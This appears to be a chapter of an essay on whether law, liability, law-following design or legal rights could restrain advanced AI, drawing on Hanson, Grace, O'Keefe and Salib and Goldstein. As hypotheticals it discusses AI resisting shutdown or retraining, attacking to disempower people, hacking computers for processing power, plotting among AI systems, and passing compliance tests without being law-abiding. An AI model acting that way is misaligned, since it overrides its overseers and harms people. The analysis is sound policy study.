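The record may overstate how well law would contain AI, because companies have always needed people to carry out their plans, and some of those people report offences. Suppose 50 people know about an offence and each has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them reports it that year is 64%. If AI agents did most of the work and only five people knew, the chance would be 10%.

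O'Keefe and colleagues argue that an AI agent built only to serve its owner would not fear personal punishment, which gives humans a powerful reason to obey the law. They are especially worried about governments. A would-be dictator needs soldiers, police and officials, some of whom may refuse illegal orders, but loyal AI agents would carry them out. Developers could instead build agents that refuse or report such orders.

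The record's other omission is harm too large for society to survive, since nobody would be left to write its history. Society survived every harm in the record, which gave law time to correct itself. Smokers could still sue after decades of defeats, and chemists could measure the thinning ozone layer and governments could tighten the treaty. Many aviation rules were written after crashes, even though a new aircraft needs approval before it can carry passengers.

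Liability is of little use against a catastrophe that leaves no functioning courts. Requiring approval before use is a better precedent, but it can fail even when regulators have a history of accidents to learn from, as they did when they approved the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which later crashed. A regulator judging a new kind of AI system would have no comparable history.

### The same fine for a company, a developer and an AI

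Suppose an offence carries a $400 million fine and a one-in-three chance of detection. The expected fine is about $133 million. A profit-maximising company that can pay the full fine will not commit the offence for a $100 million gain.

Suppose an AI agent breaks into other people's computers to gain processing power for a goal of its own. Its developer gains nothing from the break-in but has to pay the fine. If the developer thinks there is a 5% chance of such a break-in each year, the expected cost is about $6.7 million a year, so it will buy any safeguard that removes the risk and costs less than that. But if nobody knows how to build the safeguard, the developer can avoid the fine only by withdrawing the agent. If the agent earns $50 million a year, the developer will keep running it.

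If a court fines an AI agent itself and the agent owns nothing, the agent is judgment-proof, meaning the court collects nothing even if the fine is $400 billion.

| Who is liable for the fine | Who chooses the offence | Expected fine per offence | Effect on that choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A solvent company | Its managers | $133 million | Deters if the gain is smaller |
| The AI's developer | The AI | $133 million, all paid by the developer | Only through safeguards or withdrawal |
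| An AI with no assets | The AI | $0 | None |

*Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020) describes a proposal to let AI systems hold assets so that courts can punish them as they punish companies. An agent with $30 million could then expect to lose at most $10 million for the offence. Even that loss would deter the agent only if it needed money for its goals.

A court could order a shutdown instead. Salib and Goldstein reply that this threat adds little, because a misaligned AI would already expect its owner to shut it down or retrain it. If the AI puts the chance of this at 90% even when it obeys the law, it expects only a 10% chance of continuing. With a one-in-three chance of detection, breaking the law lowers that by about three percentage points, compared with 33 for an AI that otherwise expected to keep running.

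### Hanson's case for law over shared values

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people worry too much about whether future AI will share human values and too little about whether it will live under the same laws. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he answers the philosopher David Chalmers, who warned that powerful AI with the wrong values would probably bring disaster. Hanson finds three reasons to fear AI with different values, and says people have the same reasons to fear foreigners.

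One is an inherited fear of strangers. Our ancestors could keep the peace only with people they knew, but trade, contracts, law and treaties now keep it between people who have never met. These require each side to know what to expect of the other, but not to share its values.

Another is that richer newcomers will outbid us for scarce things, such as houses with a sea view. Different values would help here, since newcomers who preferred mountains would leave the coast to us. Hanson concedes that horses fared terribly when cars replaced them, because most could no longer earn their keep, but he argues that people, unlike horses, can save. At a return of 5% a year after inflation, $10,000 grows to about $115,000 in 50 years, and returns might be higher in a richer AI economy. But the savings are worth something only if AI systems respect property, and people with no savings would still need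 help.

Hanson takes the remaining fear, of war and theft, seriously. He argues that nations have reduced both mainly by making commitments and monitoring important acts, and that empathy has contributed little. So he thinks the better response to a potentially dangerous neighbour is to improve those methods. He later added that he did not mean there was nothing to fear from robots or that their values made no difference.

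Hanson has also compared choosing future robots with choosing a country to live in. As long as robots are roughly as capable as people, he argues, we should want capable, law-abiding trading partners. Once they far surpass us, we will be more like retirees abroad, who have few skills to sell but can live well if the locals respect their property. He thinks people would be safest if AI systems settled disputes among themselves under the same law they used with us, because they could not easily take our property without weakening protections they also relied on. He would therefore mix people and AI systems and avoid separate institutions for each.

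### Grace on why the strong might keep the law

Katja Grace, whose objections to the usual argument for AI catastrophe appeared earlier, at first doubted that law could protect people from far more powerful machines. It seemed to her that an AI would gain by robbing a person whenever the property was worth more than the cost of taking it plus the value of trading with that person. She later decided that this reasoning wrongly treats a whole society as one AI facing one person.

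On her account, law is a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is under attack. If there were 100 equally powerful AI systems and humans had the combined power of five of them, ten systems could easily overpower the humans, but they would then face the other 90. To succeed, the plotters would need to win over a majority without anyone warning the rest. If each system they approached had a 10% chance of reporting them, the plotters' chance of recruiting 50 others in secret would be about 0.5%.

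Even a majority that could coordinate to rob a minority has a reason not to, because robbing one group would make it easier to rob another, and many of the majority's members could be among the next victims. Neither this fear nor the difficulty of plotting depends on human kindness. Grace accepts that empathy also restrains people, but thinks law provides much of the restraint, because even widely disliked groups usually fare better than they would without it. She says she has not studied this extensively, and her claim about law is the part of her case that most needs evidence.

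Grace also argues that rules are easier to check than values. An outsider can find out whether a company gave its workers toilet breaks, but can hardly tell whether its break policy reflects the right values. People already rely mainly on rules to control organisations more capable than any individual, and she expects the same to hold for AI somewhat more capable than people. The record partly supports her, since West Virginia could check Chemours's discharges against a numerical limit. But rules are easier to evade than a general duty to do no harm, as Volkswagen showed.

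Both defences weaken if power becomes concentrated. Grace says that an actor stronger than everyone else combined does not need to worry about law, and that if the first AI gained such power almost at once, its values would probably matter most. She also warns against any obvious dividing line in society, because potential attackers could then guess, without plotting, which side the others would join. The difference between people and AI is such a line. Grace hopes that a wide variety of robots and human-machine combinations would blur it. If most of the 100 systems in the example were copies of one model, they might not need to plot.

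Another objection is that Grace and Hanson are mainly concerned with robbery and conquest, while most of the companies in the record did harm as a side effect of trade. DuPont paid its workers and suppliers while it polluted the river. AI systems could likewise respect every contract and property right and still make the air or water unfit for people, unless the law covered that harm too. Grace's definition also excludes laws that let one group rob another. Legislatures can pass such laws, so her argument for people's safety applies only if AI systems do not capture the legislature.

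### AI that follows the law by design

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that, at least where the stakes are high, the law should require AI agents to refuse illegal actions even if their owners order them. They contrast the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man", who obeys the law only when he expects breaking it to do him more harm than good, with the people the philosopher H.L.A. Hart described, who accept rules as guides to their own conduct. Deterrence is designed for Holmes's bad man, but a developer might be able to build an agent that behaves like the people Hart described.

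Such an agent would also make it harder for people to break the law. Volkswagen's managers would have needed someone else to write their test-detecting software, and Purdue's would have had to write their own false statements to the DEA. In government, it could protect people who have no remedy in court. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner could sue a human warden, but if an AI agent did the same in a state that is immune from suit, he might have nobody to sue.

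The proposal has precedents in company law, which O'Keefe and colleagues take as a model for AI. States grant charters only for lawful purposes, directors must not knowingly cause the company to break the law, and courts can dissolve persistent offenders. The record is discouraging, since Purdue was subject to rules of this kind and pleaded guilty twice. Lawful behaviour may still be easier to design into AI than into companies, because a developer can test an agent's behaviour before release, which nobody can do with a company.

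AI systems increasingly seem able to understand the law. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report that an early ChatGPT model earned no better than a B on law school exams, while OpenAI's later o3 model earned several A+ grades. But an AI that knows the law may still not obey it, because no one has solved the problem of making an AI do what its developer intends. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want governments to test agents before using them in sensitive roles, though a capable agent that recognised the test could pass it without being law-abiding.

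Intent is a smaller obstacle than it seems, because a developer can require an agent never to make false statements to obtain property, even though a court may be unable to say whether the agent meant to deceive. Strict obedience to the law also causes problems. The workshop report notes that people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as speed limits, and that automatic compliance could make some rules stricter in practice than legislators expected.

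Nay, who heads an AI company, argues more broadly in *Aligning AI Agents with Humans through Law as Information* that law can be a source of goals for AI. Developers cannot list every action they want an AI to avoid, just as parties to a contract cannot foresee every dispute. Statutes and court decisions show how societies fill such gaps, and they have more democratic legitimacy than a developer's own ethics. Nay expressly leaves enforcement aside, so his proposal could help a cooperative AI understand what people want but would not restrain an uncooperative one.

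Obeying the law also would not prevent legal harm. No effective rule stopped DuPont from releasing PFOA in 1984, so a law-following agent could have helped it double production. Leaded gasoline was legal for decades. Law-following AI would make existing rules more effective, but people would still have to recognise new dangers and write rules for them.

### Legal rights for AI systems

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, argue that people would be safer if AI systems had some legal rights. They start from present law, under which an AI is its owner's property. An owner has good reason to replace an AI whose goals only partly match the owner's, and a capable AI that predicted this would have reason to resist. They model the conflict as a game in which each side either attacks or leaves the other alone. For people, attacking includes shutting down or retraining the AI, and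 for the AI it means permanently disempowering people.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | People 1,000, AI 1,000 | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People leave AI alone | People 0, AI 5,000 | People 3,000, AI 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if neither attacked, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. The exact numbers are arbitrary, but their order matters, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other assumptions would produce a different game.

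They argue that a right not to be shut down would not solve the problem, because people could not credibly promise to respect it as AI grew more capable. They propose giving AI systems rights that companies already have: to make contracts, own property and sue for injuries. A contract could not secure peace directly, since a catastrophic breach would leave nobody to sue. But ordinary contracts would let people and AI systems trade, perhaps computing power for medical research, and either side would lose that trade if it attacked the other.

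In their example, peace would be the better response to peace only if trade were worth more than 2,000 to each side. If trade brought each side 200 a year indefinitely, it would be worth 2,500 at an 8% discount rate, which is enough. But if the AI expected to need nothing from people after five years, trade would be worth only about 800 to it, and attacking would again be its better response. Trade also doesn't change the best response to an attack, so peace would still require each side to believe that the other wouldn't attack.

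Salib and Goldstein expect people to have something to sell for longer than many assume. An AI that earns $1,000 an hour designing drugs might pay a person $20 an hour to check invoices, even if it could do the job better itself. This arrangement makes sense only while computing power is scarce. If another copy of the AI could check the invoices for $5 an hour, the AI would have no reason to hire a person. Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to moderately powerful systems and accept that an AI that could reliably overpower humanity might need nothing from us.

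*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and proposes giving AI systems inalienable ownership of their weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and of the computing resources they need to exist. It argues that they would stay loyal to this arrangement partly because it would protect them from one another, which resembles Hanson's reason for sharing one legal system. But an AI that owned its weights could presumably refuse retraining, and people would then lose one of their main advantages over a misaligned system.

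An AI that owned property would have something to lose, so it could be fined. But companies have also used property and access to the courts to protect themselves. Tobacco companies used appeals to delay their corrective statements for eleven years, and Johnson & Johnson moved its talc liabilities into a new company. An AI with the same rights could also hire lawyers and lobbyists.

Critics also fear that rights would make it illegal to switch off a dangerous AI. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that courts routinely balance conflicting rights, and that American law would pose no substantive obstacle to an off switch. Companies also have rights, and the DEA could still freeze a drug distributor's shipments immediately if it found an imminent danger. But Congress narrowed that power in 2016 after lobbying by the industry. A legal off switch could also become harder to use once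 AI systems, or the companies that profit from them, had money to spend on weakening it.
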